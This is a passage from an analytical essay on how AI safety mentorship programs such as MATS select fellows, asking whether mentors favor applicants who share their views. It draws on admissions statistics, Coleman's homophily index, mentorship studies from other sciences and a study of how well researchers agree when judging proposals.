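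The same commenter made this point in reply to the claim that alignment has plenty of good ideas and lacks only people to carry them out. If mentors' projects all come from similar beliefs, the field could still gain a lot from people who understand the problem well enough to work on something else. So a program that required belief in AI risk could end up with more disagreement about which research to pursue.

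Whether the test would favor applicants who share the mentor's assumptions depends on what it rewards. Two of Lermen's questions invite applicants to argue the other side, and an informed skeptic could also answer the remaining two, which ask only why something could or might happen. A reviewer who graded knowledge of the arguments would let that skeptic in, but one who wanted people who "already get it" might not. The reading requirement is riskier, because testing applicants on a list of preeminent voices also tests them on how those writers frame the problem. Someone who came to worry about AI through computer security, for example, could have a well-developed view of the danger and do badly at reciting Yudkowsky's.

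Lermen also imagined putting someone as opinionated as Nate Soares in charge of MATS. He guessed that Soares would remove 80% of the mentors and cut the program to 10 or 20 people. Lermen wasn't sure this would work out well, and someone replied that it would almost certainly work out poorly. Since the choice of mentors determines which minority agendas have a sympathetic judge, cutting so many would probably narrow the field more than any question on an application form.

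### Useful work without the belief

The main objection to the test came from the commenter who favored leaving selection to mentors. This commenter thought people could build good tools for alignment researchers without believing in existential risk. Habryka disagreed, saying that someone who didn't care about the risk would take the highest-paying job, which wouldn't be building those tools.

The commenter replied that people who are indifferent to existential risk don't work only for money. They may also work out of curiosity or pride in doing a job well, and the commenter thought a program could make useful bargains with them. Habryka answered that helping to build more powerful AI satisfies curiosity and pride more easily.

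He is probably right about many people over a whole career, since AI companies offer hard problems and very good pay. He is less convincing about a single project. Someone who enjoys building reliable software may spend a few months on a tool that safety researchers then use for years, and where the builder works next doesn't matter much to those researchers. The two were partly arguing about different things, because a program can hire a contractor just to build a tool but has to choose a fellow partly for what they will do afterward.

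The same commenter later accepted this in part, saying they supported tests of "value alignment" but expected applicants to game Lermen's questions easily. The closed-book rule stops applicants from looking up answers on the day, but they could still memorize four short answers the week before. Once a program used such questions, forums and coaching notes would soon contain good answers. Applicants can presumably also game MATS's existing score for how they rank AI risks, at least to some extent.

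Habryka's own view of admissions is a further problem for the test. He thinks a growing field with money and prestige attracts people who work hard to look like what its gatekeepers want, which makes the usual signals less reliable. Kidd had pointed out that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, which he took as a sign of rising standards. Habryka replied that he would expect the same fall under his theory, because more people would be trying to get in. If he is right, a written test of belief would be among the first things these applicants learned to pass. A long conversation or a history of thoughtful writing, for example, would be harder to fake, and Lermen did want a measure of that kind, similar to LessWrong karma but harder to game.

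A strict test could also lower the technical skill of the people a program admits. The commenter expected the loss to be small, while another participant thought that people who were deeply worried about AI, technically strong enough and not already committed elsewhere would be "exceedingly rare". The loss depends on what share of applicants pass. Suppose 2,200 people apply for 120 places, their technical ability is normally distributed, and it is unrelated to whether they pass the test. If the program takes the 120 most able applicants, they will average 2.0 standard deviations above the typical applicant. If half the applicants pass the test and the program takes the 120 most able of those, the average falls to 1.7. If only a fifth pass, it falls to 1.2, which is a large loss. The real loss would be smaller because programs measure ability imperfectly, so some of the people turned away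 would have been less able than they looked.

### Average fellows and outstanding ones

Another commenter in Lermen's thread suggested that both sides could be right about whether fellows had improved. MATS selected its early cohorts more for engagement with what was then a niche field, and later ones more for coding skill. The early participants might have been slightly worse on average but more varied, and so included more outstanding people. If a few people account for most of a field's progress, the early cohorts could have had more impact overall.

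In an invented example, an early cohort has 60 people whose ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A later cohort has 100 people who average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 1. If anyone above 3 counts as outstanding, the early cohort would have about 1.4 outstanding people and the later one about 0.35, even though the later cohort is larger and better on average. The early cohort would also have about five people below -2, compared with one in the later cohort.

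This fits Lermen's memory that a few people in 4.0 impressed him more than almost anyone in 8.0, and that 4.0 also had more people he considered very incompetent. But that is one person's memory of two cohorts, and the commenter described the idea as about 80% "armchair reasoning" and 20% observation.

Even if the pattern is real, engagement may not have caused it. The comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* contain another explanation. The first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years but had never had a program like this to apply to. Most of those people have now been through it, so later and larger cohorts contain fewer of them. A stricter test could identify the few who remain, but it couldn't increase their number.

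### Execution and strategic knowledge

Kidd and Habryka disagreed even about how to interpret the fellows' scores. Kidd said measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors wanted little besides machine-learning skill, and because MATS had become good at supplying it.

The ratings MATS has since published show a flatter trend than Kidd described. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of MATS's unsigned May analysis, gives average ratings out of 10 of 7.20 for cohort 6.0, 7.34 for 7.0, 7.16 for 8.0 and 7.52 for 9.0, the last of which came after the exchange. However, each rating averages domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment. Execution could have improved while safety knowledge declined, leaving the overall rating about the same, and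 Kidd and Habryka would then both be partly right. Separate averages for the four would help settle this, but the analysis doesn't include them, or any ratings for the early cohorts that Habryka preferred.

Kidd largely accepted Habryka's account of the mentors, and considered their growing preference for execution over strategic knowledge "a feature, not a bug". He thought the average fellow was spending much more time on experiments and less on strategy documents than three years earlier, and he welcomed the change.

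Habryka saw a coordination problem. Large, fast-growing organizations want people who can run experiments, and they have the most money and jobs to offer. If mentors treat MATS as a hiring pipeline, they will push it to produce those people even if the field also badly needs people who can decide what is worth doing. He added that most of the mentors whose research he admires don't necessarily know what is most important for the field. That is a good reason not to leave strategy to mentors, but it also makes it hard to believe that a newcomer could show strategic judgment by answering four questions.

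The mentor who had picked fellows happy to sit and think also joined the exchange and questioned whether concern about existential risk was the right thing to look for in technical researchers. They said such concern was sometimes a good proxy for wanting to understand intelligence deeply, but programs shouldn't confuse the two. Habryka partly conceded the point. He would still want anyone he hired at Lightcone to share its mission, but he felt much less strongly about requiring this across the field, and could imagine being excited about a program devoted to understanding intelligence.

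Kidd also predicted that the balance might shift back toward strategic knowledge. He expected AI to replace or supplement more of the work of "Iterators", the MATS term for people who mainly run experiments within an existing agenda. Habryka doubted that the category captured anything important, but Lermen had given much the same reason for wanting fellows to read the foundational texts. If mentors can hand most of the coding to an AI, they will have less reason to choose fellows for speed and more reason to choose those who notice when an experiment isn't worth running. Mentors might then start asking applicants about strategy themselves, whether or not MATS adopts a test.

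## Do mentors choose agreement or ability?

If every fellow in a cohort thinks like their mentor, the mentors may have favored applicants who agreed with them, or the strongest applicants may have happened to agree. Telling these apart requires measuring how far a mentor's picks differ from the applicant pool, and comparing applicants of equal ability. Sociologists have had a good way to measure the difference since the 1950s. The comparison is much harder, and nobody seems to have made it for alignment mentors.

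### Coleman's index

The sociologist James Coleman published the measure in 1958. Currarini, Jackson and Pin (2009), in *Identifying Sources of Racial Homophily in High School Friendship Networks*, apply it to friendships, but it works for mentors too. Let H be the like-minded share of the people a mentor picks, and w the like-minded share of the pool. Coleman's index is

(H − w)/(1 − w)

The index divides the excess of like-minded people among the picks by the largest excess possible. It is 0 when the picks have the same share of like-minded people as the pool, and 1 when every pick is like-minded. It is negative when the mentor picks fewer like-minded people than a random draw would give on average.

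Dividing by the largest possible excess matters when groups differ in size. *An Economic Model of Friendship* (Currarini, Jackson and Pin, 2007) describes one American high school where 85% of white students' friends were white and 85% of Black students' friends were Black. But white students made up 51% of the school and Black students 38%, so the index was 0.69 for white students and 0.76 for Black students.

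In a hypothetical program, 30% of all applicants share a certain mentor's framing, as do 50% of applicants to the mentor's stream and 60% of those the mentor picks. The index is (0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.43, when measured against the whole program, and (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.20, when measured against the stream's own applicants. Only the 0.20 can reflect the mentor's choices. The difference between the two figures is due to self-selection, provided the program's earlier screening treated everyone alike.

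An index for a single mentor would mean very little. A mentor who drew two names at random from an evenly split pool would get two like-minded people a quarter of the time, for an index of 1, and two dissenters just as often, for an index of −1. It helps to pool many mentors' picks. A study would need about 190 picks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in the share of like-minded picks from 50% to 60%, and all the MATS streams together ranked 189 applicants for summer 2026.

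Even a well-measured index doesn't show where the excess comes from. Currarini and colleagues used a model of how students form friendships to separate whom students prefer from whom they meet. They estimated that students of every race valued a friendship with someone of another race at roughly 65% to 85% of one within their own. The bias in whom they met varied much more. It was almost zero for White students and nearly six times as large for Asian and Black students. Groups with similar preferences can therefore end up with quite different friendships.

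Currarini and colleagues also warn that their model attributes the effects of any omitted factor to preferences and meetings. Coleman's index has the same limitation when applied to mentors, because agreement may be correlated with ability, and the index could then show a preference for agreement when mentors are choosing for ability.

### How applicants ranked AI risks

The May analysis of MATS's summer 2026 applications has no measure of what individual mentors believe, so nobody can use it to calculate the index for them. The closest thing it has is a question about AI risk. Applicants put a set of risks in order, and MATS scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives the results by fifths of the applicant pool. The last column follows from the two before it:

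| Fifth, by match to the reference order | Average score | Got a work test, interview or ranking | Ranked by a stream | Ranked, as a share of the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Third | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

Streams ranked people in the highest fifth about four times as often as people in the lowest. Compared with the lowest fifth, people in the highest fifth were about twice as likely to get a stream's attention and, once they had it, about twice as likely to be ranked.

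The AUC, another summary of the pattern, is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen one whom no stream ranked. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For the risk-ranking score, the AUC was 0.646 across all applicants (95% interval 0.607 to 0.688) and 0.612 among empirical applicants at the last stage, where mentors choose (95% interval 0.562 to 0.661). So part of the association arises before mentors choose, through central screening and applicants' own decisions, but much of it remains when they do. The comparison is imperfect because the first group includes every track and the second only one.

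Coleman's index shows a similar pattern. If we count the top two fifths as agreeing with MATS, this group makes up about 40% of all applicants, 48% of those who got a stream's attention and 59% of those whom streams ranked. The index for ranked applicants is then 0.32 measured against all applicants and 0.20 against those who had already got a stream's attention. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the second figure suggests that streams, which make the last decision, still favor people who see AI risks as MATS does.

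But the score measures agreement with MATS, which can differ from agreement with a mentor. It comes closest to measuring the premise and contains almost no information about bets or taste. If a mentor ranks risks differently from the reference, applicants who agree with that mentor will get low scores, and a preference for agreement in that stream would weaken the overall association.

Other signs of attachment to the field predicted less. MATS counted the kinds of AI safety programs and organizations applicants had been involved with, and at the last stage this count had an AUC of only 0.518. Time spent on AI safety was somewhat more predictive, at 0.573. If mentors mainly wanted insiders, both numbers would probably be higher, although the count gives a weekend course the same weight as a year of research.

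### Skill and experience

People who rank AI risks the way MATS does may also be better prepared for research. Someone who has spent two years on safety projects has had time to learn both the usual arguments and the usual methods.

MATS gave empirical applicants a composite score for their research, technical and soft skills. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.823 for the composite across everyone who chose the empirical track. That figure is inflated because MATS used the composite to decide who reached the last stage, and almost nobody below the cutoff could appear on a stream's list. Among those who reached the last stage, the AUC was 0.678, still higher than the 0.612 for the risk-ranking score.

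A more useful test is whether the risk-ranking score adds anything to the composite. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the score raised the AUC from 0.678 to 0.705. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.006 to 0.062, so the true gain could be zero, or it could be 0.06, about a third of the composite's own improvement over chance.

The data lean toward mentors choosing ability and ignoring agreement, but the composite doesn't measure ability alone. It gives more weight to research experience close to the streams a person applied to, so someone who has worked on a mentor's agenda gets a higher composite partly for that reason. Holding the composite fixed may therefore remove some of the agreement the test is meant to detect.

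Applicants with higher composites also tended to get onto more streams' lists (rank correlation 0.25), which suggests that mentors value some of the same things. If each stream had picked only people who shared its particular bet, the overlap would probably have been smaller. But a correlation this low is also consistent with mentors wanting different people, as yams said they did.

Selecting for apparent ability doesn't always select people who will do well. According to MATS, scores on a timed coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78, but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Selection may explain part of this, because a person admitted with a poor coding score presumably had some other strength, which would hide the value of coding among those who got in. Still, the weak correlation makes it risky to call a preference for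 high scorers a preference for the best researchers.

Mentors' ratings can't settle the question either. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60% to 70% of the variation in the separate ratings of each fellow. A mentor who enjoys working with someone like-minded could rate that person higher on everything, including research execution. Researchers who used those ratings to measure ability would then count the mentor's preference as evidence of the fellow's ability.

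### Who vouches for the applicant

Applicants could name up to two referees, and the streams read the references. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization, compared with 7.2% of all other applicants.

"Everyone else" includes 412 people with no classified reference. Streams ranked only three of them, and many had left the process before they would have needed a referee. Excluding all 412 raises the comparison figure to 8.9% and shrinks the advantage from 12.4 percentage points to 10.7, which is still large. The same correction cuts the advantage of having an academic referee in AI or machine learning from 4.1 points to 1.6 and eliminates the small advantage of having a referee from the AI industry. Applicants with a government or policy referee keep an advantage of about two points.

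A referee who works in AI safety could help an applicant for several reasons. The referee may share the mentor's assumptions, and since people tend to recommend those who agree with them, the applicant is more likely to share those assumptions too. The applicant may have done good work in a relevant job. Or the mentor may know the referee and have a better idea of how far to trust their praise, which would make the applicant easier to judge, as in the screening models. A mentor with no interest in an applicant's beliefs could still favor the applicant for either of the last two reasons.

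The advantage of having a safety referee is also smaller where mentors make the decision. Among empirical applicants at the last stage, having one predicted being ranked with an AUC of 0.568. In earlier cohorts, MATS found that such references modestly predicted mentors' later ratings, but other information in the application accounted for most of this. The references may therefore reflect some ability, though mentors' overall impressions of mentees can skew the ratings.

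### Taste and skills across streams

MATS also tried to measure research taste directly. Many empirical streams asked applicants to assess an invented research direction involving nanobots, and 393 people took the test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that the final score predicted rankings with an AUC of 0.634, about the same as the composite's 0.624 for the same people. Streams ranked 47% of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations, compared with 28% for answers that met them, 21% for answers that came near and 12% for answers that fell below.

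The taste score barely correlated with the composite (0.03), so it doesn't seem to be another measure of the same skills. Adding it to the composite raised the AUC by 0.045, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.095. This is compatible with mentors wanting good judgment as well as technical skill.

The people who took the test were stronger to begin with. Their average composite was 2.68, compared with 2.25 for those who didn't take it, and streams ranked 26% of them but only 11% of the others. MATS flagged 24 test takers for misusing AI. They scored about as well as the top tier, but streams ranked only three of them. Their results lower the AUC, so the test probably predicted mentors' choices a little better among people who took it honestly.

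MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* gives average taste scores of 54.2 for ranked applicants and 50.4 for the others, so the two groups overlapped a lot. On a separate writing test for policy and governance applicants, both groups averaged 3.2, although only 82 people took it and streams ranked 16 of them.

Whether the taste test measures ability or agreement depends on its marking scheme. If applicants earn marks for spotting a missing control group in the nanobot research, almost any good researcher could do well. If they earn marks for holding a certain view about which safety problems are urgent, good researchers who disagree would lose marks. Even then, the test would measure agreement with whoever wrote the scheme rather than with each stream's mentor, because the same scheme applied to every stream.

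The streams did want different skills. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the empirical streams by subject and estimates how each skill affected the odds that a stream in the group would rank an applicant. Converted into multiples of the odds, the estimates for the three largest groups are:

| One standard deviation more of | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Control and oversight |
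|---|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Software engineering | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Soft skills | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

An applicant one standard deviation better at mathematics had about three times the odds with interpretability streams, but slightly lower odds with streams that test models for dangerous capabilities. These estimates are rough because each group of streams ranked 41 to 60 people, and only about half the applicants had all five scores.

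These differences support the idea that mentors want different people because their projects need different skills. But they can't rule out a preference for agreement, because none of the five scores measures beliefs. Mathematicians who apply to interpretability streams may also share those mentors' assumptions more often than other applicants.

Breaking the data down further, by stream, doesn't help. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams that each ranked 5 to 24 people. Some streams' rankings closely matched the composite, and others correlated negatively with it. But a random ordering of only five people would often produce a correlation of 0.5 or -0.5.

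The May analysis contains 31 studies, and MATS made no overall correction for running so many, so some of the smaller associations may be chance. The fourfold difference across the risk-ranking fifths is probably not chance, because it is so large and regular, but its cause is uncertain.

### Evaluators in other fields

Researchers outside alignment have had better data. The cleanest design assigns evaluators by lottery, so that applicants can't choose evaluators who are similar to them.

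In *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?*, Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga (2012) studied the exams for Spanish judges and prosecutors from 2003 to 2007. Candidates first took the same multiple-choice test. Those who passed took two oral exams, on different areas of law, before a nine-member committee. A randomly drawn surname initial determined which committee they faced. The committees varied in how many members specialized in the subjects of the first oral exam, mainly civil and criminal law.

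The 2009 working paper by Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga covers 27 committees and more than 21,000 registered candidates. Committees with one standard deviation more expertise in the first exam's subjects marked that exam 0.25 points lower out of 25. But the candidates who finally succeeded with the more expert committees were stronger in those subjects. They had scored 0.42 points higher on the multiple-choice test, or about 5% of a standard deviation.

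The effect is small, and it lost statistical significance when the researchers added the committee's age, gender and experience to the analysis, though the estimate hardly changed. A committee may also dilute its members' preferences. The effect could be larger for an alignment mentor who chooses alone, or smaller if that mentor tries hard to find people unlike themselves.

The lottery rules out self-selection, but other innocent explanations remain. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga acknowledge that experts might demand more in their own subject because they can judge it more accurately, or because they think it matters more. The study's data can't separate these two explanations.

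Danielle Li found a way to do so with grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). If reviewers merely know more about their own area, strong applications in that area should do better and weak ones should do worse. If reviewers are biased toward their area, the weak ones should gain too. An invented example shows the difference, with each figure giving the chance of funding:

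| | Strong application | Weak application |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the reviewer's area | 30% | 10% |
| Inside it, if the reviewer only knows more | 38% | 2% |
| Inside it, if the reviewer is only biased | 38% | 18% |

Someone who looked only at strong applications couldn't tell knowledge from bias. The test requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reviewers and that also covers rejected applications. Li could get this because many applicants had nearly finished the research they were proposing and published it whether or not they got funding. She matched applications to those papers and used the papers' citations to judge the applications' quality.

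In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an early draft of the study, Li (2013) used almost 100,000 applications and treated a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Good applicants attract more citations, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would have mixed the effect of relatedness with that of quality. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

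Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter-standard-deviation increase in quality. But reviewers were also better at recognizing good work in their own area. Li estimates that treating related applicants as unrelated would have lowered the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), the published version, says the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers at around 3%. So a mentor could be biased toward familiar work and still be the best person to judge it, and evidence of bias alone wouldn't show that someone else should make the choice.

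Citation is an imperfect sign of agreement, though, because alignment researchers often cite a paper to explain why it is wrong. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, looked at co-authorship instead, using peer-review data from the publisher PLOS. Co-authorship is probably a better guide to shared assumptions, because people seldom write papers with someone whose whole approach they reject. It is less useful for newcomers, many of whom haven't written a paper with anyone in the field.

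*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau et al., 2016) found that evaluators gave lower scores to research proposals closer to their own field. Perhaps they notice more flaws in work they know well. An interpretability mentor might likewise be harder on interpretability applicants than on a physicist whose methods they can't fully check.

The Spanish exams show that examiners can mark harshly and still recruit people similar to themselves, so this finding contradicts the others less than it may seem to. But it is a reason not to assume that closeness leads to favoritism. Closeness of subject is also different from closeness of framing, and none of these studies shows which would matter more to a mentor.

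### A study that could settle it

A study of alignment mentors would have to record framings before selection starts, and could do so by giving mentors and applicants the same short questionnaire before applications open. It might ask how likely an AI catastrophe is (the premise), whether methods that work on today's models will work on much more capable ones (the bet), and which of two experiments they would run next (taste). An outside group would keep the answers and tell applicants that mentors will never see them, because applicants would otherwise have a reason to write what the mentor wants to hear.

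Every applicant would also complete the same research task. Assessors from several agendas would score it without knowing how the applicant, or the mentor they were applying to, had answered the questionnaire. A write-up can still reveal its author's framing, so the assessors should also guess what that framing is. If they guess much better than chance, the scoring wasn't blind.

Mentors would then choose as they normally do. For each stream, the researchers would compare applicants with similar blind scores and see whether the mentor ranked the like-minded ones more often. Coleman's index, with the stream's own applicants as the baseline, would measure how overrepresented like-minded applicants were among the mentor's picks before adjusting for ability. Since one cohort has barely enough picks to detect a moderate preference, the study would need to cover several cohorts or several programs.

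Even when applicants have equal scores, mentors might prefer like-minded ones because they find those applicants' work easier to judge. An experiment could separate this from a preference for agreement. Mentors would agree to read a few extra applications that couldn't lead to a place. Every mentor would see the same research in a given application, but half would see it with a short statement of their own framing and half with a statement of a rival one. If the statement changed their decision, the quality or familiarity of the research couldn't be the reason. If 100 mentors each read four of these applications, there would be 200 readings of each version, enough to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points if mentors accepted 20% of the less popular version.

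The researchers should also follow what people produce later, including those whom mentors turned down, and have assessors score that work blind as well. If mentors hold dissenters to a higher standard, the dissenters they admit should produce better work on average than like-minded fellows. If mentors just find dissenters harder to judge, the admitted dissenters should do slightly worse. In the earlier screening example, their average ability was about 1.2, compared with 1.4 for like-minded fellows. Mentors could distort this comparison by giving less help to fellows who disagree with them, so the study would also need to record how much time each fellow got.

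## What a shared framing gains and what range of views it costs

Mentors who choose like-minded mentees presumably expect better research from them, but nobody seems to have tested whether this holds in alignment. The nearest thing to a test is MATS's comparison of fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them.

### What predicts mentors' ratings

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* uses a regression to predict each fellow's average rating from several facts in their application. For cohort 7.0, these were a coding-test score, level of education and a tally of relevant background. For 8.0 and 9.0, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety.

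| Cohort | Fellows | Variance in ratings explained | Variance that random numbers would explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 8% | 5% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 34% | 11% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26% | 13% |

Even random numbers explain some of the variance when a cohort is this small. The last column gives the average amount they would explain, assuming the formula used three facts for 7.0 and seven for the later cohorts. Applications were therefore almost useless for predicting ratings in 7.0 and moderately useful after that. MATS says the result was less than 25% in every cohort, which doesn't match its own figures for 8.0 and 9.0. No single fact predicted ratings strongly in all three cohorts.

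MATS attributes much of the remaining variance to what happens after admission, such as the project and the fit between fellow and mentor. The formula doesn't measure how far a fellow agreed with their mentor, so this doesn't support a mentor who might defend choosing like-minded people as choosing for fit. The closest measure is motivation to work on AI safety, which mainly reflects acceptance of the premise that AI safety matters.

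These ratings couldn't show that agreement improves research, even with a good measure of agreement. The mentors who chose the fellows also rated them, and one of the four things they rated was "mission alignment". If a mentor gives two fellows identical scores for domain skill, research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but gives one 8 for mission alignment and the other 6, their averages differ by half a point even though the mentor thinks their research is equally good.

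MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in cohort 9.0. Those with a referee from an AI safety organization averaged 7.65, and the others averaged 7.31. A difference of about 1.3 points in mission alignment alone would be enough to produce that gap. Fellows with an academic referee in AI or machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for everyone else, and half a point is a large difference in these data. The fellows with academic referees may have done worse research, or their mentors may have thought they knew or cared less about AI safety.

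Leaving mission alignment out of the average wouldn't solve the problem, because mentors' overall impressions of a fellow affect the other three ratings too. And applicants whom mentors turned down have no ratings.

It would be better to have outsiders judge the work, but this helps only if they can agree on what good work looks like.

### Whether researchers prefer the same ideas

In *TASTE*, an Anthropic paper from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton studied whether AI models can judge safety research proposals. They needed human judgments for comparison, and found that experienced researchers often disagreed.

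Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research center, judged them. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them judged the proposals for each question. They first scored the proposals alone, from 1 to 5, and recorded their confidence. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about twelve minutes per question, and revised their scores.

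Baig and colleagues checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair. Coin tosses would match half the time. The initial preferences matched 53% of the time, and discussion didn't help overall, with 49% matching afterward. Only the judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion did clearly better than chance, matching 68% of the time. That figure comes from 65 comparisons, so it has a simple margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

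The researchers could have some ability to pick the better proposal even though they agreed only 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair is better and each researcher independently picks it 62% of the time, two researchers will agree 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53%, of the time. Averaging enough of these weak judgments would give a fairly reliable answer.

But much the same rate of agreement could come from two equal camps of researchers that always prefer rival kinds of proposal. Two researchers would agree if they were in the same camp and disagree otherwise, so a random pair would agree about half the time. Each camp would think its own members had excellent judgment and the other's had terrible judgment. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because their average rating would only show which camp was larger.

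The discussions suggest that both explanations are partly right. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement, so the shares are rough. In 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, the text or its relation to the question was unclear, or one researcher didn't know about earlier work. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about the facts they expected to find, such as how well a technique would generalize or how future AIs would behave. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. So at least two fifths of the disagreements came from something close to a guess about the facts or a personal preference.

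When an application includes a research proposal, it is hard for a mentor to claim that they select purely on quality, because even if they apply their own standard carefully, an equally experienced colleague may have preferred the proposal they rejected. The claim is more believable when the difference between proposals is large. Among confident judgments after discussion, agreement rose to 83% when the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, though fewer than 20 comparisons met that condition. Mentors with far more applicants than places will have many close decisions, and a slight preference for applicants who agree with them could decide many of these without the mentor noticing.

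The study is a limited guide to real admissions. It had only ten raters, who sometimes judged work outside their own area. All the proposals were for empirical research, so the results don't show whether theorists agree more or less. One system wrote all the proposals and filtered out weaker ones, which probably left them closer in quality than proposals from a large pool of applicants. Mentors also consider résumés, references and often interviews, and they may agree more about who is a good researcher than about which idea is best.

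### Protégés who moved away from their mentors

Other sciences have records of mentees' whole careers. Mentors seem to think more highly of mentees who resemble them. In a 1981 study, Blackburn, Chapman and Cameron asked 62 highly productive academics about their most successful protégés, and the academics overwhelmingly named people whose careers were essentially the same as their own.

Outside measures of success lead to a different conclusion. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. Talented students tend to find talented mentors, which makes it hard to tell what the mentor contributed. To reduce this problem, Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who matched on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor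 in each group later won a scientific prize. The students in a group should have been about equally promising, because nobody knew yet which mentor would win.

Students of the future prizewinners had about twice the odds of winning a prize themselves. In the same regressions, protégés whose topics differed more from their mentor's were also more likely to win prizes, to be elected to the US National Academy of Sciences, and to achieve both along with very high citations. The coefficients for topic difference range from 1.84 to 3.02 in log-odds. If the measure goes from 0 to 1, as such measures usually do, each 0.1 increase was associated with odds about 20% to 35% higher.

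Protégés who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor were less likely to win a prize. The size of this effect is unclear because the article gives two figures. In its text, going from no joint papers to all joint papers lowers the log-odds of a prize by 1.5, which would cut the odds by 78%. In its table, the drop is around 3, which would cut them by about 95%.

This is decent evidence that people can do very well after leaving their mentor's topics, but it doesn't show that mentors should admit people who disagree with them. Ma and colleagues matched future prizewinning mentors with comparable mentors, but they had no similar way to match independent protégés with loyal ones. Successful scientists may have more freedom to change topics, and prize committees look for a contribution that is clearly the candidate's own. A protégé could also have agreed with their mentor about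 everything at 25 and moved on to other topics at 40.

Early work partly suggests the opposite. In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) studied 18,856 life scientists who had trained under one mentor as graduate students and another as postdocs. They compared the wording of abstracts that the scientists and their mentors had published before the postdoc ended, leaving out joint papers. They counted trainees as continuing in academia if the trainees later trained someone themselves, which about 40% did.

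Trainees were more likely to continue if their two mentors' work was dissimilar, and also if their own work resembled each mentor's. In the full statistical model, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still helped, but similarity to the graduate mentor added nothing useful. Liénard and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of combining two kinds of expertise, which requires a trainee to stay fairly close to both.

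The number of people the postdoctoral mentor had trained improved the fit of the study's model almost five times as much as the dissimilarity between mentors did. Each additional trainee per decade for the postdoctoral mentor was associated with 8.9% higher odds of continuing.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Working on a mentor's topics may help someone get their first permanent job, while moving away from those topics may help them later do prizewinning work. If the same is true in alignment research, a like-minded fellow could look better for several years and still contribute less in the end. Ma and colleagues found a similar delay when they compared students of future prizewinners with matched peers. The students had fewer citations for about the first ten years, then overtook their peers.

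Liénard and colleagues can't isolate the effect of selection either. Trainees chose their postdoctoral mentors, so those who moved to a different kind of lab may have been more able or more adventurous to begin with. The researchers found no significant effect of moving to more successful mentors or into more productive areas, which rules out two explanations but leaves many others. Everyone in both studies had also found a mentor willing to take them, so neither study shows what would have happened to the people mentors rejected.

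Having mentors with different expertise may also be risky. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with more diverse supervisors were more likely to train many students later, but also more likely to train none. This is a reason to let some mentees work with people from two agendas, particularly in a program that aims mainly to produce a few outstanding researchers. It is less relevant to whom a single mentor should choose.

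### The same preference in two different programs

It is easier to work out how like-minded selection affects a cohort's range of views than how it affects the quality of the research. Suppose there are two views about which research is worth doing, coded −1 and +1. We can measure the range of views by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If half the cohort holds each view, the mean is 0, everyone is 1 away from it, and the variance is 1. If everyone agrees, the variance is 0. In general, if a share *p* holds one of the views, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*).

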